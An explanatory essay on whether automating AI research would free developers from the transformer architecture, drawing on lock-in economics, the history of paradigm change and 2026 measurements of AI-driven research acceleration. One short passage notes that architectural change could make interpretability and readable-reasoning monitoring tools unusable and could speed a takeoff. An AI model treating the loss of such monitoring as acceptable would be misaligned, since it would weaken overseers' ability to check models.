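# Would Automated AI Research Escape Architectural Lock-in, and What Would Follow for Takeoff?

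## What architectural lock-in and automated AI research mean

Architectural lock-in occurs when AI developers keep building on one design, even if a better one exists, because switching is expensive or hard to coordinate. In automated AI research, AI systems propose, run and judge experiments on AI with little or no human work. Nearly all leading AI models descend from the transformer, a design that eight researchers working at Google published in 2017. That may be because of the transformer's merits or because of lock-in. If AI systems take over the research, they might change designs faster than people have or run into the same obstacles.

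### Networks, tokens and the transformer

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications of vectors by matrices, whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens to translate English into German. Training sets the weights. At each step, the network predicts a token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the correct token, works out how a small change in each weight would have improved the prediction, and makes those changes. The smaller model in the 2017 paper went through 100,000 steps in 12 hours. The architecture, which developers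 choose before training, is the set of operations the network applies, their order, and how information moves between them.

A transformer given the words "The keys to the cabinet" has to predict the next word. If each word is one token, the model turns each token into a vector (512 numbers in the smaller 2017 model) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because nothing else in the network records word order. Each of the five positions now has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer adds an update to that vector, so what an early layer contributes remains available to later ones. Attention layers move information between positions. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. It multiplies one position's query with another's key to get a relevance score, scales the scores, and applies the softmax function to turn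 them into weights that add up to 1. The update is the weighted average of the values, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the number of entries in each key. If the scaled scores at "cabinet" are 3 for "keys", 1 for "cabinet" itself and 0 for the other words, then "keys" receives about 78% of the weight, and the update consists mostly of information from "keys", including the fact that it is plural. A feed-forward layer then expands each position's vector separately to 2,048 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. After several rounds of attention and feed-forward layers, the model converts the last position's vector into probabilities, and "are" should be more probable than "is".

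The transformer displaced recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. A recurrent network needs as many sequential steps as there are tokens, while a transformer in training handles all positions at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. After three and a half days of training on eight chips, the larger 2017 model beat the best earlier systems at English-German translation by more than two points on a standard measure of overlap with human translations. So the transformer initially won on merit, but part of its advantage depended on the length of the text. Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. As Vaswani and colleagues pointed out, an attention layer needs less computation than a recurrent one only when the text has fewer tokens than each token's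 vector has entries. That was true of single sentences but is not true of the book-length inputs that current models accept.

### Four grades of change

Changes to a design of this kind come in four grades.

1. **A changed component.** The layout stays and one part differs. The position vectors are an example: the 2017 team tried fixed wave patterns and vectors learned in training, and got nearly identical results.
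2. **A hybrid.** Some attention layers stay and cheaper layers take the place of the rest. An example is a model with full attention in one layer out of four and linear attention, whose cost grows only in proportion to the text's length, in the other three.
3. **A replacement for attention.** No attention layers remain. An example is a language model that consists of state-space layers, which carry a fixed-size summary of the text from token to token, with feed-forward layers in between.
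4. **A different way of learning.** Training itself changes. An example is a network that goes on altering its own weights while people use it, where today's models normally keep their weights fixed once training ends.

Adopting a different way of learning is closer to a change of paradigm than to a change of architecture in the strict sense. A paradigm is the combination of architecture, training method, tools and standards of success that a research community shares.

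People who say a company is "switching" away from transformers often confuse these grades. A developer that replaces three-quarters of a model's attention layers with layers that need less compute has built a hybrid, which still depends on attention. Before 2017, researchers already used attention, nearly always alongside a recurrent network, so the leading translation systems of the time were hybrids. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, removed recurrence altogether but kept the existing way of learning, including an optimiser that was already in common use.

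The grades measure how far a design departs from the standard transformer, not how important the change is. A looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before writing the next token, keeps attention and so counts only as a changed component, but it could matter a good deal to anyone who monitors a model by reading what it writes. The grades also affect estimates of the turnover rate, μ, which is the average number of major architectural changes per year at the frontier. For the years since 2017, μ is high if every changed component counts as major and at or near zero if only replacements for attention do, so an estimate is hard to interpret unless its author states which grades it includes.

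### Path dependence and lock-in

A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order of early events and not only on the merits of the options. Such a process can end in lock-in, where switching to another option is difficult, but it doesn't always. Early accidents may decide which design everyone uses, even if everyone could still easily switch to another.

The transformer's dominance alone is poor evidence of lock-in, because developers would also stay with it if no better architecture existed. Suppose a rival architecture would produce equally good models with 10% less computing. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on training would save $100 million a year by switching, but it might still refuse if rewriting the software, retuning the training recipe and risking a failed run would cost several times as much. That would be lock-in through switching costs. Lock-in could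 also come from a failure of coordination, where switching would pay only if chip designers and toolmakers moved at the same time, and none of them wants to go first. Distinguishing either kind of lock-in from the lack of a better rival requires evidence about the alternatives and the cost of moving to them.

### How far automation had come by late 2026

Writers use "automated AI research" in broader and narrower senses. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, applies the term to any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development. By that definition, automated AI research began some time ago. The narrower sense covers only one end of that range, where AI systems do nearly all the work.

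Toner and colleagues also distinguish between two kinds of work. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs and fix bugs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas should get scarce computing time. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with engineering. A new architecture requires both, because someone has to think it worth trying and someone has to make it run fast enough for a fair test. Workshop participants disagreed about how far automation would go. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress to a high degree of automation or an early plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

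In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026), the company's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, and people still set the priorities and assess the results.

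Anthropic rates its own research work on a scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 its model Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude studied how staff and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Grading error alone probably doesn't explain such a large rise, but the exact level deserves some caution because a Claude model was rating Claude's work.

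Those figures describe who does the work. The best outside evidence on whether the work goes faster comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal data. The resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

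The public part of the case rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate what its models could do then, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

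METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. Growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Outsiders can check the speed-up far better than the claim about its cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration, but according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks too. This gap is unfortunate for the question of lock-in because the cost of testing a new design at full scale is the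 kind of bottleneck that needs examining.

Doubling the overall rate of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*; Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability grows through training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows at rate c and algorithms improve at rate s, total progress is c + s. To double that total while c stays the same, algorithmic progress has to rise to 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times its old rate. If c is between half of s and all of it, the multiple is 2.5 to 3, and Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Algorithmic progress depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and progress varies with the square root of their product,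 then two to three times the progress from the same experiment compute takes four to nine times the labour. Because each new idea is also harder to find than the last, Cotra raises the estimate to roughly tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

The tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. A more robust conclusion is that when experiments are the scarce input, a lot of extra labour produces a modest amount of extra progress.

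None of this measures architectural change. Better training data, longer training on tasks with checkable answers, and a series of component changes could all double the rate at which benchmark scores rise without replacing attention. The METR assessment is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research at one leading company, but not that μ has gone up.

### From lock-in to takeoff

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. It is separate from the date when AI reaches that starting point. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use a milestone near the starting point called the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the stage at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. After METR's assessment, they all forecast that this stage would likely arrive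 in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Someone could accept that date and still expect a slow takeoff if further progress must wait for chips or long training runs.

Whether automated research would escape lock-in, and what would follow, depends first on whether the field is locked in at all. If the transformer leads on merit, architectures change as fast as researchers discover better ones, and automation helps by widening the search. If the field is locked in, a better design may already have been published, and a faster search would do little until switching became easier.

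Architectural lock-in has several causes. A design that many people use attracts more tuning and more tools, which make it even more attractive. Economists call this increasing returns. Research communities have built habits and reputations around familiar methods, and engineers have tailored chips and software to the operations that transformers use. A design that works well in a small model may also perform poorly in a large one, so proving its value requires expensive tests at large scale.

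Automation may not weaken all of these sources of lock-in equally. AI agents that write code quickly could reduce the work of rebuilding software for a new design, but they could just as well improve the transformer, which would raise the standard that any rival has to meet. A full-scale training run takes many chips whether a person or an AI designed the experiment.

If the obstacles give way, the effects depend on how much the architecture changes. New architectures might speed up a takeoff, including one driven by better software on a fixed stock of chips. Safety researchers would face a more immediate problem, because they have built tools for reading or changing a model's internal representations around the transformer's layers and residual stream. Many of their monitoring methods also rely on models that reason in readable text. A new position vector would probably leave most of this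 work usable, but replacing attention would make tools that read attention weights unusable.

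## How increasing returns keep a technology in place

Increasing returns, which make a widely used design even more attractive, occur in many industries besides AI. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether increasing returns can leave an industry stuck with an inferior technology.

### Arthur's model of two technologies

The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who published its best-known version in 1989. An earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), describes two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each picks the technology worth more to them at that moment and keeps it for good.

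What a technology is worth depends on the adopter's own taste and on how many people have already chosen it. For someone who prefers B, A is worth a + s·n(A) and B is worth b + s·n(B). Here n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters, s is the gain from each of them, and b is larger than a. This person chooses A anyway if a + s·n(A) is greater than b + s·n(B), which rearranges to

n(A) − n(B) > (b − a)/s.

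In words, people who prefer B choose A once A's lead exceeds their preference for B divided by the gain per earlier adopter.

Suppose someone prefers technology B to technology A by 10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. This person will choose A only if it leads by more than 20 adopters. Say that A is worth 20 to them and B 30 before counting earlier adopters. With 60 adopters of A and 45 of B, A is worth 50 and B 52.5, so they pick B. With 66 adopters of A and still 45 of B, A is worth 53, so they pick A. People who prefer A already choose it, so from then on everyone does and the lead can only grow. At that point, a subsidy of just over 0.5 would win back the next adopter who prefers B. A hundred adoptions later, the subsidy would have to be more than 50.

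Until one side reaches its threshold, each arrival moves A's lead up or down by one, as if by coin toss. If both groups are equally attached to their favourites, each technology wins half the time, after a little over 400 adoptions on average. Merit still has some influence. If people who prefer A valued it at 30 more than B, they would not switch to B until it led by more than 60, and A would win about three-quarters of the time. B would still win the remaining quarter because of the order in which people arrived.

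This lock-in requires increasing returns. Hydroelectric dams get more expensive as the good sites run out. When returns diminish like this, adopters drift towards whichever option is less widely used, and the market ends up shared. Arthur also points out that two technologies with increasing returns can coexist if the gains from further adoption level off.

The technology that wins can be the worse one in the long run, even if all adopters have the same tastes. In an example from Arthur's 1989 article, the first adopter would get a payoff of 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B, but B improves faster with adoption and would overtake A if more than 30 people adopted it. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second. Later adopters therefore choose A too, and nobody finds out how good B would have become.

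Arthur got these results from a simplified model in which adopters cannot wait, do not think about what later adopters will do, and choose between technologies that nobody owns. Most of the later dispute concerns those three assumptions.

### The typewriter keyboard

The most famous supposed example is the QWERTY keyboard. According to Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), a Milwaukee printer named Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to keep the typebars, the metal arms that struck the paper, from jamming. The gun maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines, few enough that a rival layout could still have overtaken it. Rival machines without typebars had no jamming problem, and some came with an "Ideal" keyboard whose home-row letters could spell more than 70% of English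 words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which teachers taught on Remington's layout. Offices bought the layout that most typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers built keyboards to suit the typists. Few employers had reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. David also cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s on a layout August Dvorak co-patented in 1932. In those experiments, faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. If that was right, the industry had for decades ignored an improvement that was almost free.

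The story that QWERTY locked out a better keyboard, Dvorak, is probably wrong. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) disputed both the history and the evidence for Dvorak's superiority. The Navy's study compared the Dvorak typists' first day with their last, but it compared the QWERTY typists' average over the first four days with their average over the last four, which hides some of their improvement. A better-controlled government study by Earle Strong in the 1950s found no advantage for Dvorak. According to the encyclopedia entry *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Strong's retrained typists needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. He then gave speed training to both them and a matched group of QWERTY typists, and the Dvorak group did no better.

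So QWERTY is weak evidence that markets get stuck with bad technology. It is still decent evidence for David's mechanism, because the layout outlasted the jamming problem it was meant to solve, and even manufacturers with no technical need for it adopted it. David's later reply to critics, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000), defines path dependence in a way that leaves open whether the outcome is good.

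### When is lock-in a mistake?

The dispute had conflated several claims. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) separates them into three degrees of path dependence, which it illustrates with the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Sony's Betamax. If the formats were equally good and chance settled on VHS, the path dependence is first-degree, because history mattered but nobody lost anything. If VHS turned out to be worse in ways that no one could have foreseen, it is second-degree, and people may regret the outcome but could not have avoided it. Third-degree path dependence, the only kind the paper counts as inefficient, requires an error that people knew about, or could have known about, and could feasibly have avoided or corrected.

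They doubted that anyone had documented a real case of it, because a known, fixable error is a business opportunity. In Arthur's example, someone who owned B could pay the earliest adopters a little over 6 each to make up the difference between 4 and 10, then recover the money once B had pulled ahead. The history of video recorders supports them. Betamax had the American market almost to itself for close to two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling VHS machines with four hours of recording time, which buyers wanted. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by more than two to one by mid-1979.

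However, third-degree cases are so rare partly because of how Liebowitz and Margolis count costs. If organising a switch would cost more than the switch is worth, they regard keeping the existing technology as efficient, however good the alternative. Lowering the cost of organising and carrying out a switch can therefore change their conclusion. A company might sensibly refuse to adopt a better architecture if the move would take a large engineering team two years. If AI agents could do the same work in a month, refusing might become a third-degree error, even though neither architecture had changed.

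Nuclear power is a harder case than video recorders for skeptics of lock-in. The economist Robin Cowan traced the dominance of light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, largely to the US Navy, which chose the design for submarines and paid for much of its early development. By the time electricity companies wanted civilian reactors, light water had a long head start, and gas-cooled and heavy-water designs were developed too late to catch up. Cowan cites engineers' judgements that some of these alternatives were better, but this is hard to settle because none of them received comparable investment. Liebowitz and Margolis make the same point about early electric cars, since nobody can know how good a neglected technology would be after a century of development. The same problem affects comparisons between the transformer and designs that have had a tiny fraction of its tuning.

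Cowan also built a model in which nobody knows at the start which technology is better. Each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about its merits. Individual adopters have little reason to try the less promising option, because most of what they learn would benefit others. A planner who counted those benefits would try the less promising option more often. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this is, at least in principle, a correctable failure of decentralised choice.

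### Switching together

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that firms with identical preferences and complete information switch technologies when all of them would gain. With incomplete information, they may not switch even if they all want to.

Suppose two laboratories use the same architecture, and each would gain 5 if both moved to a new one. A laboratory that moves alone loses 4 because it has to build every tool itself, and a laboratory left alone on the old architecture loses 1. With complete information, the first laboratory knows that the second would rather follow and gain 5 than stay and lose 1, so the first moves and the second follows. With more laboratories, the reasoning starts from the last one, which will follow if all the others have moved. The one before it can count on that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier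 laboratory, back to the first.

If the first laboratory thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other will follow, its expected result from moving is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 4, or −0.4, so it stays. If the other laboratory has the same doubts, neither moves and both miss out on 5. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. In this example, either laboratory would move if it put the chance above about 44%, so a credible announcement could be enough to get both to move. Announcements are less useful when interests differ, because a firm that prefers the old design has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance to follow.

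People can be fairly good at abandoning an inferior product. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 laboratory experiment by the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. Participants in a simple experiment face much less uncertainty than companies choosing an architecture, so the result is better evidence against lock-in among well-informed users than against lock-in in general.

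### One laboratory with thousands of AI researchers

Much of the coordination problem disappears inside a single company, because a director can order every project to switch at once. Suppose 60 research projects share one architecture, and each gains 0.5 units of value from every other project that uses the same design. A new architecture would be worth 10 units more to each project. A project that switched alone would gain 10 but lose 29.5 in shared tools and know-how, so it would be worse off. If all 60 switched together, they would keep the benefits of sharing and gain 600 in total. The director should therefore order the switch if the one-off loss from converting is below 600.

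Companies can already give such orders to human staff, but automation makes this advantage easier to use. A human researcher who has spent eight years on attention layers has a personal stake in them and needs time to become equally good at something else. With AI researchers, a company can develop a skill once and copy it to every instance. It also has no reason to fear that retrained workers will leave for a competitor, which David thought kept employers from retraining typists. Like the planner in Cowan's model, it can assign a few hundred agents to a design that will probably fail, since the whole company benefits from what they learn.

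This removes one cause of lock-in within the firm, but only if someone directs the agents towards a joint decision. Thousands of AI researchers who each choose the most productive architecture for their next experiment would behave like Arthur's adopters. They might do worse, since copies of one model would probably make similar choices. Arthur found that when all adopters are alike, the first picks the option that looks better at the time and the rest follow, so the market locks in from the start. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, so for now the agents' director is a human manager whose habits may favour the transformer.

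A central director may also not know how much better a new architecture is. The director in the example knew that it was worth 10 more per project. In practice, a company may have to train a large model to find out, and coordination alone does not make the training cheaper.

### Customers, rivals and suppliers

The company has no authority over anyone outside it. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that when users must move to a new standard gradually, the earliest ones bear a disproportionate share of the burden of incompatibility. They also found that an industry can change standards too readily as well as too slowly. This excess momentum can arise because a switch strands users of the old standard.

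Customers are probably the smallest obstacle. Most of them send text to a model over the internet and get text back, so a developer can replace the architecture without asking them to change anything. Typewriter makers did something similar when they put a familiar keyboard on a new mechanism. Spulber argues more generally in *Unlocking Technology* that firms provide this kind of interoperability when it is efficient, and that coordination among consumers makes lasting lock-in rare. The argument is less convincing for customers who run models on their own machines, because they may need new software before they can use a different architecture.

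An AI company benefits from using the same architecture as its rivals, but the reason is less obvious than it is for railways. A railway benefits when connecting lines use its gauge, as the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains. AI companies don't need their models to connect in that sense, so one can change architecture while the others stay. But it then gives up some of the published methods, open-source software and shared experience that have grown up around the transformer. It could try to build up a replacement by publishing its design for others to work on, much as the companies behind VHS recruited Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi to their format, but competitors would then get the design too. If it keeps the design secret, it protects its lead but has to write all the tools itself.

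A company with enough AI engineers might accept the burden of writing tools, since they do that sort of work well. Suppliers are harder to replace. A chip designer with many customers has little reason to redesign its products for one company's unproven architecture, and the company's AI researchers cannot order it to. They can offer it a large contract or look for an architecture that runs well on its existing chips.

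## How fast human research communities have changed paradigm

Before a company orders its researchers to change architecture, someone has to be convinced the change is worthwhile. Historians, sociologists and economists have studied how quickly scientists give up ideas they built their careers on. Their findings and AI's own history provide a baseline for judging whether automated research would change paradigm faster.

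### Kuhn's paradigms and changes of architecture

The best-known account of paradigm change is Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn thought that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a paradigm they take for granted. When an experiment gives a result that conflicts with the paradigm, they usually blame the experimenter or the instrument. Conflicting results that persist are anomalies. Astronomers knew for more than fifty years that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted, but few concluded that Newton was wrong. If anomalies pile up or affect something central, the field may enter a crisis, in which scientists question basic assumptions and rival paradigms appear. A revolution occurs if most of the field moves to one of the rivals.

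Rival paradigms are hard to compare because each comes with its own view of what a good answer looks like. Copernicus's sun-centred system, published in 1543, did not predict the planets' positions much better than the old Earth-centred one. It explained more naturally why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but it conflicted with the physics of the time. An astronomer could reasonably choose either system, depending on which of these mattered more. Kuhn called such paradigms incommensurable, but he did not mean that they could not be compared. In later work he listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as standards that scientists share but weigh differently.

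Choosing between two architectures is usually easier than choosing between two paradigms. In 2017, people who preferred recurrent networks and people who preferred transformers could run both on the same sentences and compare the scores, because they already agreed on what a good translation was. Most changes of architecture are therefore normal science in Kuhn's sense, though they can still be important. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) cites evidence that most scientific breakthroughs answer a question that the field was already asking.

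Shared benchmarks can't always settle which design is better, though. Supporters of the losing design can always say that it needed more tuning or a larger model. A different way of learning may also need a different test. If a network's main advantage is that it keeps learning while people use it, a benchmark that freezes its weights won't measure that advantage. The two sides would then disagree about the benchmark, much as Kuhn's astronomers disagreed about what an astronomical theory should do.

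### Do new ideas have to wait for funerals?

Kuhn quoted the physicist Max Planck as saying that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If Planck was right, having researchers who never age or retire could have drawbacks as well as advantages.

Planck's own career is a poor example. By his account, his early work on heat won general acceptance in little more than ten years, and Ludwig Boltzmann, who was 14 years older, helped persuade other physicists.

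In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the remark against the reception of Darwin's theory of evolution in Britain. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, what appears to be this study followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age did not influence acceptance. The small minority who still rejected evolution after 1869 were almost ten years older on average than the converts. So age helped to predict who would still reject the theory after 1869, but among the large majority who converted within the decade, older scientists were no slower than younger ones.

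The first geologists to accept that continents move tended to be older. Peter Messeri studied how 96 North American earth scientists responded to the idea during the 1960s, when their field came to accept it. Those who adopted it by 1963, while most colleagues still thought it absurd, had careers 19 years longer on average than those who had not. After strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967, the age gap shrank and then reversed. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (Sobchuk and Beheim, 2025) suggests that senior scientists could take an unorthodox view because their jobs were more secure. On that reading, the possible career damage from being wrong delays the adoption of risky ideas, especially among junior scientists.

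The best evidence in Planck's favour comes from biomedicine. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. For each recent paper from a dead scientist's laboratory, they used a database's measure of similar content to find related papers, and treated those as one small subfield. They matched the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 whose star scientists were still alive, then compared how the two groups changed. Suppose that outsiders' papers fell from 10 a year to 8 in a matched subfield, but only to 8.7 in the one where the star had died. The estimated effect would be the gap between 8 and 8.7, or about 9%.

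After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Five years later, the outsiders' gain fully offset the collaborators' loss. The outsiders' extra papers were unusually influential. They published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, but no more that ranked in the bottom quarter. The growth also came from papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield.

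The stars had rarely blocked anyone directly. Fewer than 1% of them, for example, sat on a panel that judged federal grant applications. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders preferred not to challenge a leading figure. Fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's collaborators controlled funding or journals, or where researchers had settled on a narrow set of techniques.

These results show that prominent people can steer a field away from good ideas. They don't show that a field stands still until those people die, since outsiders' output rose by only 8.6% afterwards, so they were already publishing most of what they would later publish. The study also concerns normal science. Azoulay and colleagues note that a true paradigm shift may be too hard to resist or ignore once it arrives, and they caution against applying their figures to fields with a different structure.

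In May 2026, Haochuan Cui and three colleagues published a much larger study in *Science*, which followed 12.5 million scientists and seems at first to confirm Planck's claim. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) reports that the study found older researchers make more new combinations of existing ideas and fewer "disruptive" contributions that replace old ones. The measure of disruption is (nᵢ − nⱼ)/(nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ), where nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, nⱼ the number that cite both, and nₖ the number that cite only the references.

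Larrègue and Gingras make a convincing case that this formula detects changes in citation habits, whatever their cause. If only three later papers cite a paper, two without citing its references and one citing them too, it scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, which counts as disruptive. When Larrègue and Gingras added the missing country names to one of the study's charts, Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive countries in science. More than half of those countries' papers had positive scores, compared with 27% of China's.

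The study's simpler findings hold up better. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, reports that the paper a scientist cites most often typically appeared about two years before their own first publication. The average age of the work they cite rises by about one month for each year of their career. Over 30 years that adds up to two and a half years, so these scientists keep up with most new work, even though they still have a favourite paper from their student days.

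In biomedicine, the economists Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya found in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* that papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to try out newer ideas. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026), which covers 3 million scientists, proposes that each move to a new field makes a researcher a newcomer again and weakens attachment to earlier commitments.

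### Crowded fields

Even open-minded scientists have to notice a new idea before they can adopt it. In 2021, Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers and found that the most-cited papers are more likely to stay the most cited in large fields than in small ones. When a field publishes more, new papers are less likely to gain wide attention by spreading gradually from reader to reader.

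Their explanation, as Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) summarises it, is that overloaded researchers compare each paper with existing paradigms instead of judging it on its merits. Someone who reads 200 papers a year can cover a fifth of a field that publishes 1,000, but only 0.2% of one that publishes 100,000. They need a shortcut for judging the rest, and an easy one is to look for a connection to well-known work.

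Citations are an imperfect guide to what researchers believe. A paper that proposes a replacement for attention will normally cite "Attention Is All You Need", which makes attention look more dominant. A stable list of classics could also mean that the classics are right. Still, the mechanism is plausible for AI, which produces tens of thousands of papers a year.

### AI's own record

AI has changed its methods several times, and the dates are well known.

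**Perceptrons.** Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what a network with one layer of adjustable weights can do. For example, it cannot detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The output must be 0 when both inputs are off, so the threshold cannot be negative. Each weight must exceed the threshold so that either input alone gives 1, but then their sum exceeds it too, and the output is wrongly 1 when both inputs are on.

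Networks with more layers can solve the problem, but researchers had no accepted way to train them, and interest and funding declined. Paul Werbos described a suitable method, now called backpropagation, in his 1974 thesis. It caught on only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper about it in 1986, 17 years after Minsky and Papert's book. Even then, most AI researchers kept using other methods.

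**Deep networks.** In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across an image, to read handwritten postcodes. For two more decades, most computer-vision researchers designed visual features by hand. In 2012, a convolutional network called AlexNet entered an annual contest to classify photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from its top five guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. By the 2013 contest, the vast majority of entrants were using convolutional networks.

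**From LSTMs to transformers.** The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network from 1997 that learns what to keep in its running summary and what to discard. Translation systems based on such networks overtook older statistical methods around 2016. The transformer appeared in June 2017, and by 2018 most entries in the main annual translation contest used it. Products changed more slowly. In 2020, Google said its translation service had moved to a hybrid that read the input with a transformer and wrote the output with a recurrent network.

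**Vision transformers.** In October 2020, a team at Google cut images into small squares and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. With about a million training images, the model was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. With 300 million, it was more accurate. By about 2023 (a rough estimate), developers of large new image models usually chose transformers, though convolutional networks are still common in small devices. The case for switching on merit was less clear than in 2012, because researchers showed in 2022 that a modernised convolutional network could match the transformers of the time. Tools and know-how from language models probably helped transformers spread, which would be an example of increasing returns.

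| Change | First described or shown | Convincing evidence | Majority use | Wait for evidence | Wait for adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation in neural-network research | 1974 | 1986 | Late 1980s | 12 years | 2–3 years |
| Deep networks in image recognition | 1989 | 2012 | 2013 | 23 years | 1 year |
| Transformers in translation | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 | Under 1 year | 1 year |
| Transformers in large image models | 2020 | 2020 | About 2023 | Under 1 year | About 3 years |

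Image recognition and translation each changed their dominant design twice between 2012 and 2023, counting translation's earlier move from statistical methods to recurrent networks. That gives a turnover rate, μ, of a little under 0.2 a year in each field, or one change every five or six years. With so few events, the true rate could easily be half or double that.

### Would faster adoption matter?

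Once the evidence was clear, AI researchers changed their minds within about three years, and sometimes within one. Many of those who switched after AlexNet had spent years on hand-designed features. This is a good reason to doubt that researchers' stubbornness slows AI much, and it limits what automation could gain by removing that stubbornness. In image recognition, halving the wait for adoption would have saved six months, compared with more than eleven years from halving the wait for evidence.

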